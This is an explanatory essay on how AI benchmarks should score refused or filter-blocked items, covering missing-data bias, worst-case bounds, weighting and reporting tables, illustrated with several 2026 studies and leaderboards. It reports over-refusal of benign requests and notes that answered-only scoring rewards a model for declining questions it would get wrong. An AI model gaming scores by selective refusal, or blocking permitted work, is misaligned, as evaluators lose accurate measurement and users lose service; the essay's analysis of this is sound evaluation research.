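EnigmaForge, the puzzle benchmark that Eisner published in September 2026, shows how much the ranks of real models can change from one of these rules to another. Its texts are puzzles, so its block rates don't tell us how often models would block political news, but the arithmetic is the same.

A program builds each puzzle from a hidden set of facts, such as which crate belongs to which signatory, and scatters the clues across invented invoices, letters and photographs. A logic engine proves that only one solution fits the clues and that removing any clue would allow a second. The 120 puzzle families have five versions each. Some versions state the question, and 120 of the 600 set out the facts in formal notation. Others contain only the documents, so the model has to work out the problem before solving it.

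The main table ranks 25 models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses facts or gives wrong ones. Puzzles with no reply count as zero. Dividing each score by coverage gives the average over the puzzles that did get a reply:

| Model | Replies out of 600 | Published F1 | Published rank | F1 divided by coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 600 | 0.966 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 591 | 0.919 | 2 | 0.93 |
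| GPT-6 Astra | 550 | 0.906 | 6 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 445 | 0.669 | 19 | 0.90 |
| Kimi K3 | 443 | 0.628 | 22 | 0.85 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 393 | 0.625 | 23 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 424 | 0.573 | 24 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 0.023 | 25 | about 0.98 |

Claude Fable 5 ranks 23rd, below the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its score divided by its coverage is about 0.95, which would put it third, behind the two GPT-6 models in the table. This leaves out Fable 5.1, which replied to too few puzzles to be ranked.

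GPT-6 Astra also moves ahead of GPT-6 Sol into first place, but that change is probably misleading. Astra's 50 missing replies were all transport failures, and Eisner reports that they spiked at the hardest of the six difficulty levels. Astra's answered-only average therefore leaves out some of the hardest puzzles, while Sol's includes them all. Technical failures can be related to difficulty, perhaps because harder puzzles take longer and give a connection more time to fail.

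Filters blocked all 120 of the formal puzzles mentioned earlier for Claude Opus 5, along with 56 of the other 480. Its score of 0.81 therefore covers only prose puzzles. Of its 424 replies, 35 were invalid. If those scored zero, its average over the 389 valid replies was about 0.88.

The published table mixes the two rules. In the task success column, which requires the model to get every fact right and take the correct action, Fable 5.1 scores 1.7 percent (10 of 600). In the column for correct actions based on fully correct facts, it scores 71.4 percent (10 of 14). This second column appears to leave out missing replies, and the model with the lowest F1 has the third-highest score of all 25 in it.

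Eisner describes the scores of heavily filtered models as lower bounds and warns that a benchmark that scores refusals as failures has a "hidden filter-survival axis". But he sorts his main table by the score that counts blocked puzzles as zero, and most readers will see the ranking before they reach the warning.

### Scoring every model on the same items

Shared-items scoring would not fix this table, because a set common to all 25 models could contain at most 14 puzzles. It works better when fewer items are missing. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on predicting which emotion an image would evoke in an average person, using three collections of images that people had already rated. Google's filter blocked 88 images for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's blocked 34 for GPT-4.1. The main tables score those two models on the images that were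 not blocked and the open models on all the images.

The researchers then rescored the models on only the images that Gemini had processed, and did the same for GPT-4.1. The largest change was in a collection of 692 images, 58 of which Gemini had not processed. In the main table, Gemini led the open model Qwen-VL-2.5-72B by 66.9 to 65.3 on F1 score (out of 100). On the 634 images that Gemini had processed, Qwen scored 68.2 and Gemini still scored 66.9. A much smaller Qwen model also passed Gemini, rising from 64.7 to 67.9.

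The order changed because the filter had kept Gemini from attempting images that were hard to label, including some of explicit sex, mutilation and corpses. The published accuracy figures imply that the larger Qwen model labeled 27 of the 58 blocked images correctly, or 47 percent, compared with 67 percent of the rest.

The study is better evidence of how filtering shifts a score than of which model is better. Nowicki and colleagues point out that the models that changed places were statistically tied, and Qwen already had higher plain accuracy than Gemini before the rescoring. In the other two collections, where Gemini lost only 15 images from each, Qwen's score moved by less than 0.4 points.

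Scoring on shared items is fair to the models, but it changes what the benchmark covers. In this study it dropped the most disturbing images, which are among those an emotion researcher would most want to include. In the invented news benchmark, sensitive questions make up 20 percent of the full set but under 5 percent of the shared set. A's 85.0 percent is mainly a score for routine news, and it excludes A's poor results on the other 160 sensitive questions.

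The shared set also shrinks as the evaluator adds models. A third model that declined all sensitive news would remove the last 40 sensitive questions from the set. The evaluator can keep more questions by comparing two models at a time, but each pair is then compared on a different set, and the results may not combine into a single ranking.

The biotechnology company LatchBio's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks show the limits of this method. On one benchmark, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. It refused nearly all tasks about pathogens but none about zebrafish or mice. A shared set would therefore have contained little of the biology the benchmarks were meant to test. LatchBio found it "quite difficult" to compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 numerically, so it described individual tasks instead.

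Answered-only scores are also unreliable for comparing two wordings of the same prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) studied how wording affects models that grade other models' output. One judge declined a quarter of the prompts in a relevance test, while another declined none of them. As with Eisner's formal and prose puzzles, rewording a prompt can change which items a model answers, so the two scores may cover different items.

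### How leaderboards and software score a blocked item

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the evaluators behind several leaderboards had to choose a scoring rule because Anthropic's classifiers blocked many questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They could let a blocked request fail or turn on a fallback that sent it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they made different choices.

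Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, counted the fallback answers as Fable 5's own. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index with 64.9, with Opus 4.8 supplying the answers on about 8 percent of the tasks. On one component, Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53 percent, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8, with fallbacks on 9 percent of the questions. If Opus 4.8 got just under half of those right, as it did on the whole exam, Fable 5 itself answered about 49 percent of the questions correctly. Counting only those answers would have kept Fable 5 in first place but cut its lead by more than half.

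Vals AI, another testing company, used the same fallback for its main published results. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) names the benchmarks that this mainly affected, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* also reports the scores Vals AI calculated when it counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's GPQA score then fell from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

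Those two figures also give a minimum for the answered-only score. Every point lost was a question that the filter had blocked and Opus 4.8 had then answered correctly, so the filter must have blocked at least 38 percent of the questions. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89 percent of the questions it did answer. A reader who saw only the 94th place would have badly underestimated how much science the model knows.

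The overall Vals Index fell only slightly, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. Most of its tasks did not trigger the filter, so the collapse on science had little effect on the average.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, used something closer to shared-items scoring. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed without a fallback, and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 percent of the same tasks. With the fallback tasks included, Fable 5 passed 22.0 percent and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0 percent. GPT-5.5 led in both comparisons, and their agreement is more informative than either one alone.

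Artificial Analysis has kept the fallback. When it tested Fable 5.1 in September, it reported a score of 66 and said fallback models had produced about 4 percent of the output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This share of tokens can't be compared with the 8 percent of tasks it reported in June, because a blocked question may need only a short answer.

Artificial Analysis gives its general rules in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company retries a failed request up to 30 times, reviews by hand any question that still fails, and withholds results affected by persistent failures. If every available API for a proprietary model blocks a question, the model's score may fall, but the company calls this immaterial. That may be true of its current index, which is mostly office work, coding and science, but it would be a risky assumption for a benchmark of political news.

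Two of the index's components have their own rules, and both use all-items scores. In a test on long PDF documents, every model is scored out of 500 attempts, and errors and missing attempts score zero. In HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, models that cannot read images are still graded on all 1,000 questions, including 272 with an image.

An evaluator may also be using a rule without having chosen it. Inspect is free evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the research group Epoch AI uses it for its own benchmarks. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect by default scores a blocked reply like any other output. The reply typically receives zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". The evaluator can have Inspect raise an error instead, but must then set it to continue after errors, or the first block will stop the whole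 run.

Other software has done the opposite and left missing predictions out of the total. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined one case, the original scoring method for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents. Of 143 yes-or-no questions, that method scored a model called Luna on 132 and a model called Gemma on 118. It produced an answered-only score without labeling it as one, and the two models' scores covered different sets of questions. The revised method counts all 143.

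### Whether a refusal should count as a failure

The main argument for scoring refusals as zero is that a score should reflect the service people get. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* makes a version of this argument when it asks how much of Fable 5's capability its users receive.

Counting only answered items also gives developers an incentive to make a model decline questions it would probably get wrong, because this raises its score. In the invented example, B could raise its answered-only score from 81.7 to 82.0 percent by declining its last 40 sensitive questions. Extra caution that a developer introduced for other reasons would have the same effect.

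A blocked item is no evidence of what the model can do. If it counts as zero, retuning the filter can change the score even when the model has not changed, and could move the model many places in an all-items ranking. Anthropic has said that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but that they will still block some benign requests.

On multiple-choice questions, giving a refusal zero also scores it below a random guess. If B had guessed at random among four options on the 160 questions it declined, it would have got about 40 right, raising its all-items score to 72.6 percent. The rule therefore favors a model that guesses on questions about a massacre over one that declines, although neither has shown that it understood the report.

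The two sides are largely arguing about different questions, one about the service and the other about the model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organization FAR.AI, similarly argues that companies should test models for dangerous capabilities both before and after adding safeguards, because the two tests measure different things.

On some benchmarks, declining is the correct response, though both sides usually assume that a good model would have answered. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests with dangerous ones that sound similar. A model should answer the harmless requests and decline the dangerous ones, so neither an overall refusal rate nor a score over all items that counts every refusal as wrong would make sense.

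Declining can also be right when the text does not contain the answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes questions that can't be answered from the supplied passages, and gives credit for declining them only if the model also identifies the right reason. A model that declined such a question because it was about politics would therefore get no credit, even though it was right not to answer. Similarly, under the revised scoring of ConditionalQA, a model can earn full credit on an unanswerable question by returning an explicit empty list, but not by leaving out the prediction.

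A third approach makes declining neutral. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, adds points for correct answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines. If the news benchmark did this, with one point either way, A would have 800 right and 200 wrong, for a net 600, and B would have 686 right and 154 wrong, for a net 532. B would overtake A only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about two and a half times the credit for a right one. A news agency that feared publishing errors might well choose such a penalty, but it should choose it before seeing which model benefits.

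Neutral scoring suits a model that declines because it doesn't know the answer, but is harder to justify when the model declines because of the subject. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, from the Substack newsletter tairc, distinguishes refusals made for safety from those made because evidence is lacking or the decision belongs to a human official. It recommends deciding on the intended response to each item before scoring.

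For most news items, the intended response is easy to define. If the news report contains the answer, the model should give it, however grim the subject. If the question is who ordered police to fire and the report doesn't include that information, the model should point this out, which counts as a correct answer and toward coverage. Replying "I can't discuss political violence" would still be a refusal. Questions about who was morally to blame are harder, because thoughtful readers may disagree on whether a model should answer them. An evaluator who includes them should score them separately, or the ranking will partly depend on the evaluator's view of when a model should take sides.

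## Estimating the bias from unanswered items

A model's full score is the share of items it would have got right if it had answered every one. None of the scoring rules above gives this score, and an evaluator can't calculate it for a model with missing outputs. But the evaluator can often work out how wrong the published score could be, and what the missing answers would have to be for the ranking to change.

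If a provider's filter blocks a response, the missing answer is the one the model would have given without the filter, and it may be available through another access route. A refusal by the model itself is harder to deal with because the missing answer can depend on how someone gets the model to respond. The score over all items is therefore partly hypothetical for a model with many refusals.

### Three kinds of missing data

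Before 1976, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), researchers commonly assumed that their data had gone missing totally at random. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out weaker conditions under which an analyst can safely ignore whatever caused the gaps. Statisticians now usually distinguish three kinds of missing data, which *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) defines side by side. In a benchmark, the missing value is whether the model's answer would have been right:

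- Outputs are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the item. An example is a network failure that wipes out ten minutes of a run whose items are in random order. The answered-only score is then a fair estimate of the full score, based on fewer items.
- Outputs are missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on features the evaluator knows, such as topic or language. A filter might block 80 percent of protest reports and no sports reports, but block the easy and hard protest reports equally often.
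- Outputs are missing not at random if the answered and unanswered items still differ in difficulty after the evaluator has allowed for the known features. The filter might react to graphic detail, which also makes reports harder to follow, while the evaluator has recorded only the topic.

The outputs are missing completely at random if P(answered | features, correct) = P(answered), and missing at random if P(answered | features, correct) = P(answered | features). The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the topic may predict almost perfectly which items go unanswered.

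The terms have also shifted since Rubin. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that Rubin's paper never used the phrase "missing completely at random". Rubin's "missing at random" condition covered only the gaps that occurred in one dataset, while most later authors require it to hold for every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. The stricter version matters for hosted models, since a second run can leave different items unanswered.

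An evaluator can check whether answers are missing completely at random by comparing refusal rates across topics. For political news they usually won't be, because refusals cluster strongly by country and subject. But the benchmark's own results can't show whether answers are missing at random within those topics, because checking that would require the missing answers.

### The bias in an answered-only score

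The size of the error follows from a short calculation. As before, c is the coverage and a is the answered-only score. Let u be the score the model would have had on its unanswered items. The full score is the average of a and u, weighted by their shares of the benchmark:

full score = c × a + (1 − c) × u

The bias is the answered-only score minus the full score. Subtracting gives:

bias = (1 − c) × (a − u)

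Model B in the thousand-question example left 16 percent of the questions unanswered and scored 81.7 percent on the rest. If it would have answered 60 percent of the missing ones correctly, the bias is 0.16 × (81.7 − 60), or 3.5 percentage points, and its full score is 78.2 percent. The bias can also be negative, because a filter that blocked mostly easy reports about famous leaders would make the answered-only score too low.

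Survey researchers use the same formula for people who don't respond. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, illustrate it with respondents who report spending an average of $201 on clothing in a quarter. If 40 percent of the sample don't respond, and nonrespondents spend $228 on average, the survey's average is $10.80 too low. If only 5 percent don't respond but they spend $501 on average, it is $15 too low, so the bias is larger even though fewer people are missing. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and bias. A model's refusal rate similarly sets only an upper limit on the bias.

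When two models are compared, the error in the difference between their scores equals the difference between their biases. Suppose both models would score 20 points lower on the items they leave unanswered than on the ones they answer. A model's score on answered items alone is then 1 point too high if 5 percent of items are unanswered, and 5 points too high if 25 percent are. The comparison therefore favors the model with more unanswered items by 4 points. When the drop in score is the same for both models, the biases cancel out only if both leave the same share of items unanswered. Groves and Couper note that analysts often hope such biases will cancel out.

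The formula also shows which published score is likely to be closer to the full score. Counting missing items as wrong makes a score too low by (1 − c) × u, which is 9.6 points for B if it would get 60 percent of the missing items right. The answered-only score is closer whenever the model would do more than half as well on the missing items as on the answered ones, which is a reason to prefer it as an estimate of ability.

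### Worst-case bounds and the break-even point

An evaluator who doesn't want to guess u can calculate the score at both extremes. B's full score would be 68.6 percent if all 160 of its missing answers were wrong, and 84.6 percent if all were right. These are B's worst-case bounds, and the distance between them always equals the share of items missing, here 16 points. A's 80.0 percent lies between B's bounds, so the bounds alone don't show which model is better.

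The break-even point is often more informative. B has 686 correct answers and needs 800 to tie with A, so it would have to get 114 of the 160 missing questions right, or 71 percent. B got 75 percent of the 40 sensitive questions it answered, but the missing ones are probably much harder, since A got 85 percent of those 40 right and only 54 percent of the other 160. If B's score fell by the same 31 points, it would get 70 of the 160 right and finish with 75.6 percent overall. To tie, B would have to get 28 more of them right than A did, even though it scored lower than A on the questions both models answered. A is probably better at reading news, although the bounds don't rule out the opposite.

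Bounds are most useful when few answers are missing. A refusal rate like the 0.9 percent in the Swedish writing study would put the bounds less than one percentage point apart. For Claude Fable 5.1 on Eisner's puzzles, they run from 0.02 to 1.00, which is too wide to be useful. The bounds also leave out chance error, which an evaluator has to add separately.

Another approach is to fill in the missing answers under an assumption and see whether the conclusion changes. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, leaves refusals and unparseable replies out of its main analysis, then repeats the analysis with each missing answer replaced by the most common answer to that item. Combined with other choices, such as whether to keep a duplicate item, this gives 48 versions of the analysis. A finding that holds in all of them is more convincing than one from a single version.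 But the check assumes that the model would have given a typical answer to the items it declined, and this may be least true for the most sensitive items.

It is better to measure u, even roughly, by getting answers to a random sample of the missing items through a second access route. Suppose B answers 40 of its 160 missing questions this way and gets 24 right. The estimate of u is then 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 13 points. Because only 16 percent of the benchmark is missing, the margin on the full score is about 2 points. B's full score would be between roughly 76 and just over 80 percent, so a tie with A is still barely possible.

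Groves and Couper calculate that as few as seven nonrespondents could be enough to detect a very large bias, such as 40 percent nonresponse among people who spend $501. With 5 percent nonresponse and spending of $228, detecting the bias would take more than 20,000 nonrespondents. The National Research Council adds that a follow-up survey needs a high response rate of its own. If the second route also blocks half of the sampled items, the evaluator has the same problem in a smaller sample.

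### Weighting by topic

Weighting corrects the answered-only score for an uneven mix of topics. The evaluator calculates the model's score on the answered items in each topic, then averages these scores, weighting each by its topic's share of the full benchmark. B got 82 percent of the routine questions right and 75 percent of the sensitive ones it answered, so its weighted score is 0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 75, or 80.6 percent.

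The weighted estimate is lower than 81.7 percent, but it still puts B ahead of A. Weighting assumes that the outputs are missing at random, so that within each topic the unanswered questions resemble the answered ones. Here, that implies that B would have answered 120 of the 160 missing questions correctly, six more than it needs to tie with A. A's results on those questions make this hard to believe.

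The evaluator can improve the estimate by using A's results as a measure of difficulty. Suppose B got 28 of the 34 sensitive questions that A also got right, and 2 of the 6 that A got wrong. Of the 160 questions B left unanswered, A got 86 right and 74 wrong. At the same two rates, B would have got about 95 of the 160 right, or 60 percent, which would make its full score about 78 percent. But the estimate for the 74 questions A got wrong is based on only six of B's answers. If B had got 26 of the 34 and 4 of the 6 right, the same method would have put it slightly ahead of A.

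The National Research Council describes a 2005 survey on adult education in which women responded more often than men, and weighting by sex corrected for this. It also describes surveys about volunteering in which weighting by demographic group left the bias in place, because people who volunteer are more willing to answer surveys than others in the same group.

Weighting also needs some answers in every group. If a model refuses every question about Tiananmen, the evaluator has no answers on the subject to weight.

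### A test on voters whose race is known

Researchers can rarely check such corrections, because they don't know how anyone would have done on the unanswered items. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) come close to such a check in *Who Gets Counted?*. They asked language models to infer the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names. Voters there can state their race when they register, so the correct label is known even for voters a model did not label. They also ran seven conventional tools on the same voters. One of these, pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files, labels everyone.

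Among the 17,998 voters who reported being White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 50.5 percent and got 89.3 percent of those right. Pyethnicity labeled all the voters and got 78.5 percent right. Haiku's apparent lead came entirely from the names it left out, since pyethnicity got 90.0 percent right on the 9,088 voters that Haiku labeled. Keeping only the half of pyethnicity's labels with the highest confidence raised its accuracy to 94.1 percent.

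The table gives Haiku's coverage and pyethnicity's accuracy on the voters Haiku did and did not label.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share labeled by Haiku | 32.5% | 25.0% | 81.8% | 70.6% | 50.5% |
| Pyethnicity, voters Haiku labeled | 91.8% | 76.5% | 94.1% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| Pyethnicity, voters Haiku left out | 85.7% | 59.9% | 43.1% | 46.6% | 66.6% |
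| Pyethnicity, all voters | 87.7% | 64.1% | 84.8% | 76.5% | 78.5% |

According to the bias formula, scoring pyethnicity on only the voters Haiku labeled should inflate its accuracy by 0.495 × (90.0 − 66.6), or 11.6 points. The actual difference in these data is 11.5 points, which matches apart from rounding.

Weighting by each racial group's share of the sample brings pyethnicity's score on the voters Haiku labeled to 87.7 percent. This removes only 2.3 of the 11.5 points of bias, because Haiku left out the harder names within every group. Weighting a news benchmark by topic could leave just as much of the bias if a model declines the hardest reports on each topic.

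Haiku's accuracy across all voters is unknown. It would be about 45 percent if Haiku mislabeled every voter it had left unlabeled, and about 95 percent if it labeled them all correctly. To match pyethnicity, it would need to label about 67 percent of them correctly. A small test of other prompts suggests it would fall well short. On 200 voters, presenting the task as academic research raised Haiku's coverage from 50 to 82 percent, but its accuracy on labeled voters fell from 80 to 61 percent. If its original labels stayed the same, only about three in ten of the additional labels were correct.

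The missing labels distorted a comparison between groups more. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels gave a gap of 10.3 years, 6.0 years too large. To find out why, Pipal and colleagues replaced Haiku's labels with the voters' true race, still leaving out everyone Haiku had not labeled. The gap was still 4.4 years too large, so most of the error came from who was missing and the rest from wrong labels. Weighting by race can't correct this, because the voters Haiku left unlabeled differed in age from labeled voters of the same race.

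Different kinds of missing output had opposite effects, which a single refusal rate would have hidden. Haiku answered "Unknown", which the prompt allowed, for 29 percent of the voters and explicitly refused to label another 21 percent. The Black voters it labeled "Unknown" were older, averaging 55.0 years compared with 50.1 for all Black voters, and leaving out only the "Unknown" voters widened the age gap by 3.4 years. The explicit refusals were for younger Black voters, and leaving out only those narrowed the gap by 1.3 years.

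Black voters were 53 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered Democrats, and leaving out the same unlabeled voters changed this party gap by only about 4 points. Replacing Haiku's missing labels with pyethnicity's cut the error in the age gap to about 0.1 years, but raised the error in the party gap from 19 to 26 points because it added pyethnicity's own mistakes. So an evaluator who has shown that refusals barely affect a model's average score still has to check how they affect any comparison between topics or countries.

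A model sometimes keeps its lead on items that both tools answered. In a smaller test on political scientists, Haiku and a census-based tool both labeled 101 authors. With results weighted to represent the full pool of authors, Haiku got 97.5 percent right and the census-based tool 94.5 percent.

### Refusals about North Koreans in a bias audit

In some studies, uneven refusals are themselves the bias researchers should be looking for. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examines bias audits, which test whether a model treats groups of people differently. Many of these audits delete refusals before scoring the remaining replies.

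The researchers wrote 60 prompts asking how a model would feel about situations such as renting a room to someone or working with them. The person was either American or North Korean and had a current or past mental health condition. A second set asked what someone should do in similar cases, such as a request for housing assistance. Three models answered two versions of each prompt, giving 360 replies per set.

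All the confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1. On the questions about feelings, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On the questions about decisions, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. An audit that deleted these replies would have lost the clearest sign that the model treated the two groups differently.

Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and ran seven common bias-scoring tools on them. The table shows how often each tool flagged a refusal as biased.

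| Tool | Questions about feelings | Questions about decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| HurtLex (word list) | 100% | 100% |
| toxic-bert (classifier) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4.3B (model judge) | 85.7% | 69.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B (model judge) | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (model judge) | 14.3% | 8.8% |
| Mistral (model judge) | 1.6% | 0% |

HurtLex appears to detect refusals well only because it splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on its list of hurtful words. Without that entry, it flagged about a fifth to a quarter of the refusals. The two Gemma judges flagged nearly everything, including most ordinary answers.

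For the tools that could distinguish between replies, adding the refusals made the model look fairer. On the questions about feelings, Bias-Lexicon had scored replies about North Koreans as 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. With the refusals included, that ratio fell to 1.95, and the Llama judge's fell from 2.38 to 2.03. The ratios fell because polite refusals scored as unbiased and most of them were about North Koreans. Scoring refusals this way gives each missing answer a favorable value, which moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

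A better judge would not solve the problem. The Llama judge flagged the refusal itself as unequal treatment in 10 of the 154 refusals, but each tool scores one reply at a time, so it cannot detect that the model refuses one group more often than another. Detecting that requires comparing refusal rates between the groups.

The researchers' original search nearly made even that comparison misleading, because it looked for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe. Twenty of Llama's refusals on the questions about decisions used a curly one, and all twenty were about North Koreans. The search therefore found 71 of the 91 refusals, and the ratio between the two groups came out at 1.15 instead of 1.76. The ratio would have stayed about the same if the search had missed the same share of refusals in both groups.

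The researchers locally ran compressed versions of small models, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Only one model refused anything, so the study is weak evidence about how often large hosted models refuse prompts about North Koreans. Sanctions on North Korea may also explain some of the refusals. However, the problem with the scoring tools does not depend on model size and could affect any news benchmark that discards refusals before scoring replies for slant.

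### When the wording changes which items get answers

Suppose a model answers 100 news questions under a neutral prompt and gets 80 right. Under a blunter prompt, it declines 20 of them, including 12 it had got wrong, and gives the same answers as before to the rest. It now has 72 right out of 80, or 90 percent. The blunter prompt seems to improve accuracy by ten points, although the model has not corrected any of its answers.

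Comparing only the 80 questions answered both times removes this illusion. But the result then applies only to questions the model answers under both wordings, and the wording may matter least for those.

*JudgeSense* encountered this problem in its relevance test, where each model judge picked the more relevant of two medical passages under two wordings of the same instruction. Of 1,000 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 583 produced a verdict and 168 produced an unparseable reply. The other 249 returned the provider's flag for a declined request, which for Claude indicates that the provider blocked the call.

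To check whether these gaps distorted the comparison between judges, the researchers first recalculated the results on the 187 of 250 items that all three Claude judges had answered under both wordings. No result changed by more than 0.008, so the gaps had little effect on the comparison.

The comparison between wordings is less secure, because the missing verdicts are partly caused by the change in wording being tested. Statisticians call this selection on a post-treatment variable, and restricting the test to shared items does not remove it. *JudgeSense* therefore also calculates worst-case bounds. Sonnet's published agreement between the two wordings was 0.584, but it could be from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on the missing verdicts.

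In addition to the blocks, Sonnet gave unparseable replies a third of the time under one wording and an eighth of the time under the other, so the researchers do not treat its result as evidence about wording.

*JudgeSense* separately counts the pairs in which only one of the two wordings led to a refusal, which directly measures how much the wording affects whether the judge answers. Treating a refusal as another verdict would make a judge that refused everything appear perfectly consistent.

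The same problem arises with political prompts. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the material from four experiments on how people form political opinions. They varied the arguments and party cues on subjects such as fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts, then asked how strongly the model supported a policy. They found that the arguments and cues could affect when models declined to give an opinion.

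The researchers dropped a model from an analysis if more than 10 percent of its replies were missing under any condition. In their main comparison with human answers, this rule removed 18 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, including all four for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Their conclusion that models don't reason about politics as people do therefore rests on models that rarely failed to answer, whatever the prompt contained.

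For a news benchmark, it is safer to report how the wording changes the number of refusals and, separately, put bounds on how it changes accuracy. In the example above, accuracy is 80 percent with the neutral wording and between 72 and 92 percent with the blunter one, so the results don't show whether the blunter wording would make the model more or less accurate on the full set.

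## Reporting refusals beside scores

Bounds and corrected estimates help readers only if they appear next to the scores, with the counts needed to check them. Survey and medical researchers have had such reporting rules for decades, because people also decline interviews and drop out of trials.

Under the survey rules in the *Standard Definitions* of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), every case in a sample gets a final code, such as complete interview, partial interview, refusal or non-contact. AAPOR defines six response rates, and researchers state which one they used. The strictest, RR1, divides the number of complete interviews by the number of cases that were eligible or might have been, so people who were hard to reach still count in the total. The codes also distinguish a refusal by the person selected from a refusal by someone else in the household, who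 blocks the interview much as a provider's filter blocks a prompt.

For randomized trials, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT) recommend a flow diagram showing how many participants in each treatment group were assigned, treated, lost and analyzed, with reasons for the losses. The 2025 revision adds a recommendation to report how the researchers handled missing data. Separate counts for each group are essential because a combined figure can hide differences between groups. In the thousand-question example, models A and B together left 8 percent of their questions unanswered, but A left none and B left 16 percent.

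A similar diagram for B would start with 1,000 questions sent. Suppose its 160 missing answers were 100 provider blocks and 60 refusals, and that every block stopped the prompt before it reached the model. Then B received 900 questions, refused 60 and answered 840. All the missing questions were sensitive, so B received only 100 of the 200 sensitive questions. It refused 60, which is 30 percent of the sensitive questions sent but 60 percent of those it received. If the filter were removed and B refused the blocked questions at the same 60 percent rate, it would answer only 40 of them, and its coverage would rise from 84 to 88 percent.

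### Decisions to make before the run

The retry rule is not the only one to settle before seeing any results. Four decisions belong in a dated document before the full run starts:

1. **Retries:** how often to repeat a request after a technical failure, and whether the first refusal or block is final.
2. **Main score:** which score determines the order of the table, and why it suits the intended readers.
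3. **Refusals:** how each kind of missing output counts in the main score, and which items, if any, a model may rightly decline.
4. **Minimum coverage:** the share of items a model must answer to receive a rank.

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, has an unusually clear rule on refusals. It counts refusals, unparseable replies and errors as wrong, so every model is scored on the same number of questions and none can raise its score by abstaining. Because the rule is clear, readers who disagree with it know what to recalculate. The rule can be harsh. When the researchers removed the image from a question, GPT-5 models sometimes replied that the figure was missing, and the rule counted this sensible reply as wrong. The researchers kept the rule and studied such replies in a separate analysis that forced the model to guess.

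A model below the minimum coverage should stay in the table without a rank. With a minimum of 95 percent, each ranked model's worst-case bounds are at most five points apart. The same minimum should apply to any topic that gets its own score, because a model can refuse many questions on one topic and still have high overall coverage.

Some evaluators adjust their prompts to reduce refusals because they want to know the most a model can do. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, accepts this. It recommends making the adjustments on different items from those used for the final results and documenting each change and its effect.

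An evaluator may also have a good reason to change a rule later, and should then disclose the change. The plan for *AusClinBench*, written before any model was run, was to test whether the leading model's accuracy was clearly above or below 90 percent. Its author, Daniel Epstein, raised the threshold to 95 percent after seeing results, and the paper gives both figures, the date and the reason. This disclosure lets readers check that the change makes no difference on the latest figures, since the leading model's interval, 87.1 to 96.0 percent, includes both thresholds.

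### The table and the text beside it

After the run, every model the evaluator tried to test gets an entry, even if it has no usable score. For models A and B, the full table looks like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused by the model | 0 | 60 (6.0%) |
| Blocked by the provider | 0 | 100 (10.0%) |
| Cut off or unparseable | 0 | 0 |
| Technical failures | 0 | 0 |
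| Answered (coverage) | 1,000 (100%) | 840 (84.0%) |
| Correct | 800 | 686 |
| Answered-only score | 80.0% (77.4–82.4) | 81.7% (78.9–84.1) |
| All-items score | 80.0% (77.4–82.4) | 68.6% (65.7–71.4) |
| Shared-items score, 840 questions | 85.0% (82.4–87.3) | 81.7% (78.9–84.1) |
| Worst-case bounds | 80.0–80.0% | 68.6–84.6% |

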